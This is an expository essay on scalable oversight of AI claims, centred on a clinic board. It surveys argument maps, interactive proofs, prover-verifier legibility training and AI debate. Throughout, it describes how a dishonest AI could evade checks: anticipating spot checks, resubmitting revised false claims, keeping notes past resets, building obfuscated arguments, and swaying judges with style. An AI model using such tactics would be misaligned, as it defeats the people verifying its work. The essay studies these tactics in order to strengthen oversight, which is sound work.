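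For the clinic, it seems sensible to keep the map short and let the members choose between a tree and text. An AI should not conclude from their choice that they have understood the map. The experiments by Borgwardt, Alrabbaa and colleagues did not compare proofs with bare lists of the conflicting statements, so they do not show that a proof helps more. Alrabbaa and colleagues expect that comparison to show a larger effect than comparing trees with text.

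### What students gain from drawing maps

The best-known evidence for argument maps comes from teaching. Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year students at Princeton who took a twelve-week seminar between 2013 and 2017. The students spent at least ten hours a week, in class and at home, mapping arguments from philosophy papers, and received individual feedback on their maps. A control group of 56 first-year students took ordinary courses. Many had wanted to join the seminar but hadn't got a place.

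Both groups took the logical reasoning part of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the term. On average, seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and control students 0.5 more. The difference is 0.71 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which falls between a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8) by a common rule of thumb. The control group had started slightly ahead, which left it less room to improve. Adjusting for this reduces the seminar's advantage to about 1.5 questions.

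The researchers also compared 15 seminar students' essays with 44 from a philosophy lecture course with the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know which course each student had taken gave the seminar students higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding, with an effect size of 0.87.

These gains are impressive, but the maps may not account for all of them. The control students had no comparable training in analysing arguments without maps, and few students anywhere get as much feedback as the mapping students did. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the training and feedback. They also couldn't assign students to the groups at random.

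Combining more studies doesn't solve this problem. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course with argument maps. The average effect size was about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity. For comparison, van Gelder cites 0.11 for a semester at college without such a course and 0.34 for college critical-thinking courses in general. TUM Clearinghouse (2023), which summarises education research, reports a similar 0.30 from a later meta-analysis of critical-thinking teaching at all ages.

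Van Gelder, who helped develop mapping software, acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial. His comparison is therefore between separate groups of students, who may have differed in motivation or in the tests they took. According to Cullen and colleagues, most earlier mapping studies used a critical-thinking test whose two versions share identical or barely changed questions. In some later studies, students took both that test and the LSAT questions, and the effects on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Mapping courses probably do help students reason, but 0.7 may well be too high an estimate for the average course.

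### Maps drawn by a language model

The board would read a map drawn by an AI, which might be wrong, rather than spend a term drawing maps itself. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 204 people. Participants answered 15 puzzles, saw a language model's reasoning for each, and could then change their answers. About half saw the reasoning as an argument map, and the rest saw the same content as text with headings and bullet points. The model defended a wrong answer in five of the puzzles.

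Some participants were given verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from a list of clues. Those who saw argument maps followed the model's wrong answers 14 percentage points less often than those who read text, and replaced them with the right answer 13 points more often. The benefit came entirely from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points.

Other participants completed patterns of shapes, and the maps made them worse at judging the model's answers. They corrected its mistakes 23 points less often than people who read text, and rejected its right answers 19 points more often. Yet they found the maps more helpful and satisfying than the other group found the text, and spent less time on each puzzle. The reverse happened with verbal puzzles, where the maps helped people but satisfied them less.

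This supports a common worry that the neat boxes and arrows of an argument map make a weak argument look sound. It also suggests that the risk is greatest when a node relies on the AI's description of the evidence. The clues of a verbal puzzle are already statements, so a reader can compare them directly with the nodes. To check a node about the shapes in a picture, the reader has to go back to the picture. The board's map has the same weakness wherever a node summarises patient records. An AI should attach the relevant entries to each of these nodes so that the members can check the summary against them.

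Knowledge of the subject may also protect people from being overawed by the display. *Knowledge-driven enhancements for task composition in bioinformatics* describes a test in which 18 people used a program that weighs arguments about biological data. More than half of the biologists overrode its results with what they already knew about the data, though they could be wrong to do so. The board's members know their patients and their own values, but perhaps not the medical statistics.

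Omissions are harder to catch than false claims, because the map has no node for the reader to check. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues had the model defend 60 wrong answers, and two people examined the resulting maps. In 30 they found a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, in 26 false or invented evidence, and in ten a missing piece of crucial evidence. For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues report one result for all kinds of error, so we can't tell how often participants noticed the omissions. Even if they did notice them, the result might not apply to a patient's refusal, because a puzzle lists all its clues and nobody has a complete list of the considerations that bear on a refusal.

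Defenders of argument maps can reply that a map makes some omissions easier to see than prose does. Cullen and colleagues' students had to add the assumptions an argument needs but its author never states, which the software marks with a dashed border. In the board's map, "respect" is such an assumption. Most people would leave it out of a spoken argument, but once it is on the page someone can dispute it. However, the students often missed important assumptions despite their training, and van Gelder observes that even philosophers can find it surprisingly hard to map a short text. The board could sketch its own map before it looks at the AI's. If the members have an objection that the AI left out, they can ask why. This takes an hour at most and guards against omissions by the AI better than studying its map more closely.

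It is also uncertain whether skills from a mapping course would help people judge an AI's map. They might, since the LSAT questions were very different from the philosophy texts in the Princeton seminar, so the students had learned something general. The board may not need a course, because maps helped Wang and colleagues' participants with hard verbal puzzles after only a short tutorial. But that benefit seems to have gone mainly to people who said they enjoy difficult thinking, and a board can't count on having such members.

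Neither experiment tested trained people on maps drawn by an AI, and Wang and colleagues point out that their puzzles, unlike many real decisions, involve no trade-offs between values. A researcher could not score the board's view of harm as right or wrong, but could plant a faulty inference or a false record in a map like the board's and see whether people find it. The researcher could also ask them which claims the conclusion needs.

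## Questioning the AI one step at a time

Proofs and argument maps show the board the AI's whole case at once. When the case is too long to read, the board can pick parts of it and ask the AI to justify them. An AI that predicted the questions could prepare those parts well and leave its mistakes elsewhere, so the board has to choose at least some questions at random.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a radiologist claims that two scans differ, but they look identical to a board member. To test his claim, she holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. The radiologist can answer correctly every time if the scans differ, but can only guess if they don't. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, so after ten right answers she has strong evidence that the scans differ, although she still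 can't see how.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A strong prover, which may be dishonest, tries to convince a weak verifier by answering its questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties such a proof needs. It is complete if an honest prover convinces the verifier of a correct result, and sound if no cheating prover can convince it of an incorrect one, except with small probability. Soundness doesn't depend on how clever the prover is, because even a clever prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

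An AI can sometimes justify a conclusion by answering questions when it couldn't do so with a short written proof. Some inconsistent lists of yes-or-no statements probably have no short proof of their inconsistency. But Adi Shamir and others proved around 1990 that a prover can convince a fast verifier that such a list is inconsistent by answering questions that contain random numbers. This may not help a board much in practice. The prover may need an impossible amount of computing power, and a program would have to ask the questions because they are about algebra.

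### A verifier who makes mistakes

In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that does every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the program with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In the paper's example, an AI draws up a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. Each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are free, and no two sessions that share a speaker or a room may overlap. For ten sessions, that makes 100 requirements: one for each session, and two for each of the 45 pairs (one for speakers and one for rooms).

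The organiser writes out the full list of requirements before she talks to the AI, so that its answers can't influence what she checks. She then draws one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. Suppose she draws the requirement that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If the panel starts at 10:15 but the keynote doesn't end until 10:30, the check fails regardless of what the AI writes about it.

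One failed check is enough to reject the claim, but one pass means little, since a schedule with a single conflict would pass 99 of the 100 checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep a running score of the evidence. Let r be the chance that a correctly executed check catches a false claim, and c the chance that the person executes it correctly. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by

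1 / (1 − c × r)

The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she is willing to tolerate. If δ is 5%, the evidence has to reach 20. She rejects the claim at the first failed check, or if she runs out of time. The rule limits false acceptances for the following reasons:

1. Suppose the claim is false. The person executes the check correctly with probability at least c, and the claim then fails with probability at least r. So it passes with probability at most 1 − c × r.
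2. A pass multiplies the evidence by 1 / (1 − c × r), and a failure reduces it to zero. On average, a round therefore can't increase the evidence.
3. The evidence starts at 1, so its average never exceeds 1, however the AI adapts its answers.
4. If the evidence reached 20 in more than one in 20 reviews of a false claim, those reviews alone would bring the average above 1. So the person accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time.

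For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

A review has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, but the share of accepted claims that are false can be much higher. In Xie and colleagues' first search of the Model Spec, 218 of the AI's 221 reports were unconfirmed. If all 218 were false, reviews with a 5% limit could still accept about 11 of them, compared with the three reports that were confirmed. The limit also applies only to a single review of a fixed claim. If an AI kept revising a false claim and the board started a new review each time, the AI could have a better than even chance of getting a false version accepted within 14 reviews.

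The person may also wrongly reject a true claim. Let a be the chance that an honest AI answers adequately, for instance by citing the right record. If the claim must pass n checks, the person accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. This is the worst case, in which any mistake by the AI or the person leads to rejection. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one.

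### Forty costs and forty steps

Suppose the clinic's board wants new equipment within a fixed budget, and the AI answers that all forty possible purchasing plans cost too much. It lists the prices and each plan's quantities and total cost. If one total is wrong, the board might miss an affordable plan.

To avoid recalculating all forty, a board member can toss a coin for each plan, add together the quantities in the plans that came up heads, and price the combined order once. The price should equal the sum of the AI's totals for those plans. If one total is wrong, the check catches it at least half the time, because a fair coin decides whether to include that plan, and for any selection of the other plans, the price and the sum can't match both with it and without it. Rūsiņš Freivalds published a check of this kind in 1977 for multiplying tables of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues use it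 as one of their examples.

Now suppose the AI gives the board an argument with forty steps, one of which may be wrong. A member checks one step at random, so r is only 1/40. For both claims, suppose δ is 5%, the members do 95% of checks correctly, and an honest AI answers adequately 98% of the time.

| | Forty costs, added up in random groups | Forty steps, drawn one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance r that a correct check catches a false claim | 1/2 | 1/40 |
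| Each pass multiplies the evidence by | 1.90 | 1.024 |
| Passes needed to reach 20 | 5 | 125 |
| Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim | 69.9% | 0.013% |

Five passes are enough given the costs, and the board then accepts a true claim about 70% of the time or more. The board may still find this too low. If it wanted at least 80%, it could use only three checks. That would leave the evidence at about 7, so the board would have to make the checks more reliable.

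The guarantee is almost worthless for the forty steps. Even if the AI and the members each made a mistake only once in a hundred checks, the board would need 120 passes, and the guarantee would be only 9%. Longer lists are worse. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the conference organiser would need 332 passes for her 100 requirements if she did 90% of checks correctly.

Random spot checks therefore work only if a false claim must fail many of the possible checks. Otherwise the board should read every step. Reading all forty steps once would take less than a third as many checks as random draws, and the board would miss a bad step at most 5% of the time. If it rejected the argument at the first failure, it would still be guaranteed only a 6% chance of accepting a true argument. But it could reread any step that fails and reject the argument only if that step fails again. If mistakes on the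 second reading are independent of those on the first, the board would accept a true argument at least 83% of the time and a false one at most 10% of the time. Rereading would also help with random draws, but the board would need 132 draws to limit its chance of accepting a false argument to 5%, and it would be guaranteed only a 53% chance of accepting a true one.

### Free questions and random ones

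People usually ask what a term means or follow up on something that looks odd, rather than choosing questions at random. A clarifying answer adds no evidence for the AI's claim, because we don't know how likely the question was to expose a false one. If the organiser asks why the keynote is in the morning, the AI can give a sensible reason whether or not Lee has two sessions at once. The answer may still help the organiser understand the schedule and decide what to check next.

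A person who follows up on a suspicion can expose a real conflict, but nobody knows how likely she is to do so, and the AI's earlier answers may have steered her towards a harmless part of the schedule. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix questions she chooses freely with random ones. Before each round, she fixes the probability that she will draw her question at random from the complete list. Otherwise, she asks about whatever she likes. The AI sees the question but not how she chose it. Because the free questions might catch nothing, she has to multiply r by the probability of a random draw.

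This can add many passes and weaken the guarantee. If half of the board's questions about the costs were random, r would fall from 1/2 to 1/4. The board would need 12 passes instead of five, and the guarantee for a true claim would fall from 70% to 42%. If only one in five of the conference organiser's questions were random, she would need 1,663 passes instead of 332.

The board could instead ask its own questions first, without counting the answers, and then carry out five random checks. If one of its own questions got an odd answer, the board would look more closely instead of ending the review, so the 70% guarantee would still hold. This seems the better choice if the members have time for both.

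### When the steps are human judgements

Some steps, such as checking a cost, have a right answer, but others depend on judgement, such as deciding whether refusing treatment harmed a patient. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study programs that consult people or a large database many times before reaching a result. An AI that may be dishonest reports the result, and the verifier, also a program, has to check it with far fewer human judgements. Shamir's result doesn't cover this because it applies only to computations in which every part has an exact mathematical description. Earlier work got around the problem by having two AIs argue against each other, assuming one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues use only one AI and don't assume it is truthful.

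Their method can't work for every computation. If the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the result to be robust, meaning it stays the same if a small share of the judgements changes. To pass off a wrong result, the AI has to misreport more than that share. If the share is 10%, a random sample of 29 judgements has at least a 95% chance of including a misreported one. The AI also has to prove that the result follows from the judgements it reported.

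Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural requirement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few answers means little. They suggest that asking several people and taking the majority answer could make more tasks robust. This protects against careless answers, but not when one bad part makes the whole unacceptable, as in their own example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose five people judge each of forty clauses and agree that one clause is bad. An AI could hide it by misreporting only three of the 200 answers, or 1.5%. With one judge per clause, it would have to misreport one of 40, or 2.5%, so the extra judges would make random checks less effective.

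Guan and colleagues reduce the work this kind of checking takes by restoring the AI to an earlier saved state before each question, so that its answer can't depend on the other questions. Police question suspects separately for a similar reason. In a test, an image classifier stood in for the human judge, and the largest computation called it 67 million times. The verifier typically needed about 76 of its answers. The guarantee fails if the AI can keep notes that survive the reset. A board can use the same idea by asking each question in a fresh copy of the conversation.

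Both methods treat human judgements as the standard, whereas Zhang and colleagues assume that the person can be wrong. The clinic needs both views, because its board decides what counts as harm but can still misread a patient's record.

### How well people and models check single steps

Zhang and colleagues' simulations had no human participants and used a second language model as the verifier. This model did not carry out the prescribed checks or keep a score of the evidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions, it accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was right. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro,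 did better on the same questions, accepting 73% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) breaks down the stronger pair's results by subject. In mathematics, 77% of the answers that the verifier accepted unchanged were right, compared with 28% of the rest. In biology and medicine, the figures were 50% and 33%. The smaller gap there fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a verifier may lack the knowledge or tools to test difficult claims and so challenge only what it partly understands. A board with no statistician could easily limit its questions in the same way.

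The 95% in the clinic's example is therefore a demanding assumption. It has to hold in every round, even if a dishonest AI supplies accurate records in a confusing form. A success rate averaged over many people and questions wouldn't show that it does.

An older experiment by William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) gives some idea of how well people judge single steps. It tested what they called factored evaluation. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw just one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The whole claim failed if any step failed.

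The researchers collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Without an argument, judges did no better than chance. The method's best result was to accept 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. This came from a rule under which roughly the lowest rating decided each step, so one sceptical judge could get a claim rejected. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the results, and the judges' ratings of the same step varied widely. Under another reasonable rule, the method accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones.

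In eight of the nine false claims that passed under that rule, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the political statement in particular. The reviewer actually admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations. Splitting an argument makes each step shorter, but a step can still contain a subtle gap in reasoning. Judges should at least be able to receive objections in plain words, as Ought recommended.

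### Training AIs to write answers that people can check

Developers can also train an AI to write answers that are easier to check, which could raise c. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this with school mathematics problems. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. OpenAI, where the researchers did the work, reports that people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

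They instead start by training a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They then train the large model in two roles, a helpful one that earns rewards for right solutions the verifier accepts and a sneaky one that earns them for wrong solutions it accepts. The researchers then train the verifier on the new solutions as well, and repeat the cycle.

Over several cycles, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though the large model was trained only against a small one. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and more of them were right. People also became worse at spotting flaws in the sneaky solutions, although Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method may also produce an AI that is better at misleading people.

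The large model solved about 60% of the problems when the researchers trained it to write solutions that were easier to check, compared with 80% when they trained it only for right answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check, while keeping the answer. In their test, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the originals. When they trained a single model much as Kirchner and colleagues had, it was right only 22.3% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

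Better models don't always write clearer solutions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the opening parts of solutions by 12 stronger models and measured how often the weak models could then find the answer. The more accurate a stronger model was, the less its solutions tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but the third most accurate was an exception and ranked first.

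*Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025) proposes making a strong model share its tasks with a weaker one, so that the strong model has to write in a way the weaker one can continue. The strong model soon dropped its jargon and remained more accurate than its partner. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained in a similar way used more phrases, such as "this gives", that connect one step to the next. These phrases would presumably help a human reader too.

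Kirchner and colleagues' training needs problems with known answers, because it rewards right and wrong solutions differently. The clinic board's conflict has no known answer, so developers would have to train the AI on other problems and hope that the clarity carries over. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether it does. Conflicts between formal requirements might be good training problems to start with, since a solver can produce any number of lists of requirements and determine which are consistent.

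## Setting a second AI to attack the claim

A board questioning an AI may never think to ask whether a tool could avoid false alarms altogether. A second AI can look for questions the board has missed. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems this way on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Their central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

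Debate suits claims of conflict because a single example can refute them. One AI claims that no tool can meet all the board's wishes and gives its reasons. The other tries to describe a tool that does, or to name a step in the argument that doesn't follow. The board then checks only that tool or that step.

### The missing premise

Suppose the proponent argues that the clinic's three fairness wishes conflict because illness is more common in group A, but forgets to say that every available tool raises some false alarms. The opponent replies by describing a tool that flags half of the ill patients in each group and no healthy ones. If it screens 100 patients from each group, it flags 25 of the 50 ill patients in group A, 10 of the 20 in group B and nobody else, so it meets all three wishes.

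The board can confirm this by counting, so the proponent loses. The proponent can then make a new claim that includes the missing premise. The opponent's tool refutes this new claim only if somebody sells the tool. Without the opponent, the board would probably have accepted a proof with a gap.

A tool that meets every wish proves that the wishes are compatible, even if the AI that found it is dishonest. A faulty step shows only that the argument fails, and the wishes may still conflict for another reason. A board that hears "the opponent won" should therefore ask how it won before looking for a tool to buy.

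If the opponent finds neither a tool nor a faulty step, the board has some evidence for the conflict. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the opponent can search. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same premise, so an opponent from a different developer seems safer.

### What a judge can decide with two debaters

Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two AIs each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.

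The debate follows one line of objections until one side has no answer, rather than going through all the merits of both places. A side loses if even one flaw in its argument is exposed. This keeps a debate short even when a full argument would be enormous.

Suppose an AI claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. The judge asks how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the opponent says which one. The AI then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds the two AIs disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A truthful AI can't lose, because the opponent never has a false count to point to.

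A judge who works in polynomial time can decide the problems in P without help, and those in NP if one AI supplies evidence. If two AIs debate perfectly for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains coNP, so it covers lists of yes-or-no wishes whose inconsistency has no short proof. For these lists, a perfect opponent needs only one turn. If the wishes are compatible, the opponent shows a way to meet them all, and if it can't, the wishes conflict.

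No real opponent is perfect, of course. The theorem gives both AIs unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, two other programs saw the whole image and revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other against it. The judge chose the right digit 88.9% of the time when the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time when that program could win with any wrong digit.

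The clinic's proponent should likewise have to state the wishes, the facts and the conclusion before the opponent replies. Otherwise the proponent could add the missing premise afterwards and claim to have meant it all along.

### Debaters with limited computing power

An honest AI is not much use if it needs an astronomical number of steps to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates in which the honest side's work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if its rival has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed, however long the argument is.

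One AI writes out all of its reasoning, a second AI names a step it thinks is wrong, and a person judges that step. With one bad step in forty, the board needed 125 random checks, but it needs only one check if the second AI can find that step.

This also works when some steps are human judgements, because the two AIs compete. But the proponent has to write down reasoning so complete that people could check all of it if they had enough time. For a long contract, it has to justify every passage.

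Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. In their method, one AI records the result of every elementary step of a calculation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. The judge reads which step it is, the recorded result and the two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, this takes at most

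log₂(s) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. A calculation with a million steps takes about 23 bits, and one with a million million million steps takes about 63. They also proved that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂(n) bits for an input of n bits, which is 20 for a million.

These numbers are very small, but they count bits, and deciding whether a refused treatment harmed a patient takes much more effort than reading a yes or no. The theorems also go back to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and questions of human value among their unsolved problems.

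### When neither AI can find the flaw

An opponent may know that a claim is false and still be unable to say where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in *Debate update* in December 2020, after trying debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often build what the paper calls an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

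Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number from cryptography. Mathematicians know that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, but they couldn't find a way to tell the obfuscated physics arguments from honest ones.

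A debater can produce such arguments without knowing where the error is. It picks a plausible subclaim that supports its answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It uses that subclaim to argue for the answer, then defends the subclaim the same way, and so on. After many rounds, it has probably assumed something false that is substantial enough to support almost any conclusion.

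The same thing could happen with a long list of wishes. Suppose a hospital has thousands of rules for buying equipment, exactly one plan satisfies them all, and neither AI can find it. The proponent claims that the rules conflict because no plan works with scanner X and none works without it, and it splits each claim into smaller ones when challenged. The opponent can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, the hospital's managers would check some steps of a long argument, find nothing wrong with them, and hear one AI vouch for the argument and the other doubt it.

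Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find any flaw by searching, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its parts are wrong. The clinic's proof is small enough, but a proof in which a computer rules out billions of cases might be neither small enough nor robust enough.

They did find remedies for some other problems. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited it. To prevent this, they saved a copy of the AI when it made a statement and let the opponent question the copy, which has no record of the debate after that point. If the clinic's proponent said "equally accurate" early on, the opponent could ask the copy which meaning it intended.

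### Arguments that survive small errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with obfuscation by changing the opponent's task. The proponent splits its claim into subclaims, and the opponent only has to estimate how likely each one is. The proponent then picks an estimate it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the claim has a flaw that neither AI can locate, the proponent can't find a clearly wrong estimate, so the opponent wins.

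An argument might have forty steps, one of which is false, without either AI knowing which. The opponent gives each step a 97.5% chance of being true. The proponent can't show that any of these estimates is far off, but the forty 2.5% chances of error add up to one expected false step, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

A sound argument with forty steps can lose in the same way. An estimate of 97.5% for each true step is only slightly too low, but forty such errors are enough to undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest proponent only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Without one, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. They corrected their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision, because a mistake in it had led to an error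 in the main theorem.

The guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions, and the opponent may need a different strategy for each proponent. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. In this version, the opponent either challenges a subclaim or objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is right, the proponent loses.

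They give the example of a claim that is true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose the proponent says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so the proponent has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. The opponent picks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random and catches a false report with a probability of at least

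(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the proponent had said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could have changed the result, and the opponent's chance could have been as low as one in 50. The opponent would object to such an argument.

Each paper may need its own argument, with further subclaims. With three levels like the first example, one run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 runs would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims beneath it, reading everything could mean reading almost a million subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgement only by asking for answers.

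This is a problem for conflicts that an AI establishes by ruling out options one at a time. If it claims that each of 10,000 purchasing plans fails, a single mistake could overturn the conclusion, so the argument is about as sensitive as it could be. The clinic's proof, by contrast, covers every tool with a few lines of algebra, and the opponent can check each line. To defend a conflict in a debate, an AI therefore has to find the reason behind it. If it can't, the board may keep looking for a plan that doesn't exist, which wastes time but is probably less harmful than giving up a wish unnecessarily.

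### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people. They asked about ten little-known developments in science and technology. For example, participants had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only supported exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

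In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite answers in three short turns each. In consultancy, one AI argued for a single answer, right or wrong, and responded to questions. The table shows how often people or groups of people chose the right answer.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
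| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate, which is worrying because consultancy resembles how most people use AI today.

These results are encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The single judges of debates also started below 50%, so some of them could have improved by changing their answers at random. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because another group, who read a debate before discussing it, improved from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The voting figures are not separate evidence, because Carro and colleagues calculated them by combining the judgements of people from the other debate conditions.

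The discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 62.2% afterwards. The clinic's members could therefore each judge the disputed step and write down how sure they are before they talk. Confidence was somewhat informative. Of the judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate, 75% were right, but only about a quarter of all judgements were that confident.

Judges also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain fallacies or rely on information that readers had already seen. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong.

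None of the four tricks had a significant effect by itself. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary long-windedness may matter less. Still, the effect appeared even though every speech had to stick to the facts of the story. The clinic can partly protect itself by ignoring everything except the opponent's tool or the step it names. Readers of a detective story can't do this, because they have to weigh all the clues together.

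### When the second AI knows more than the judge

Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges, and the results were mixed. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger judges probably knew most of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate.

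Debate seems to help when it gives the judge new information. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested debates in which the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see, and the debates made judges more accurate. Of the human judges who answered a questionnaire afterwards, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. These debates may have worked largely because they showed the judges the relevant passages.

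Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed that advantage. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the AI that had solved the problem. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

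In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less once a critic was present, and treated the criticism as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible and also applies to people. An opponent can't help the board much if it knows no more statistics than the members do, or if they don't count the patients in its example.

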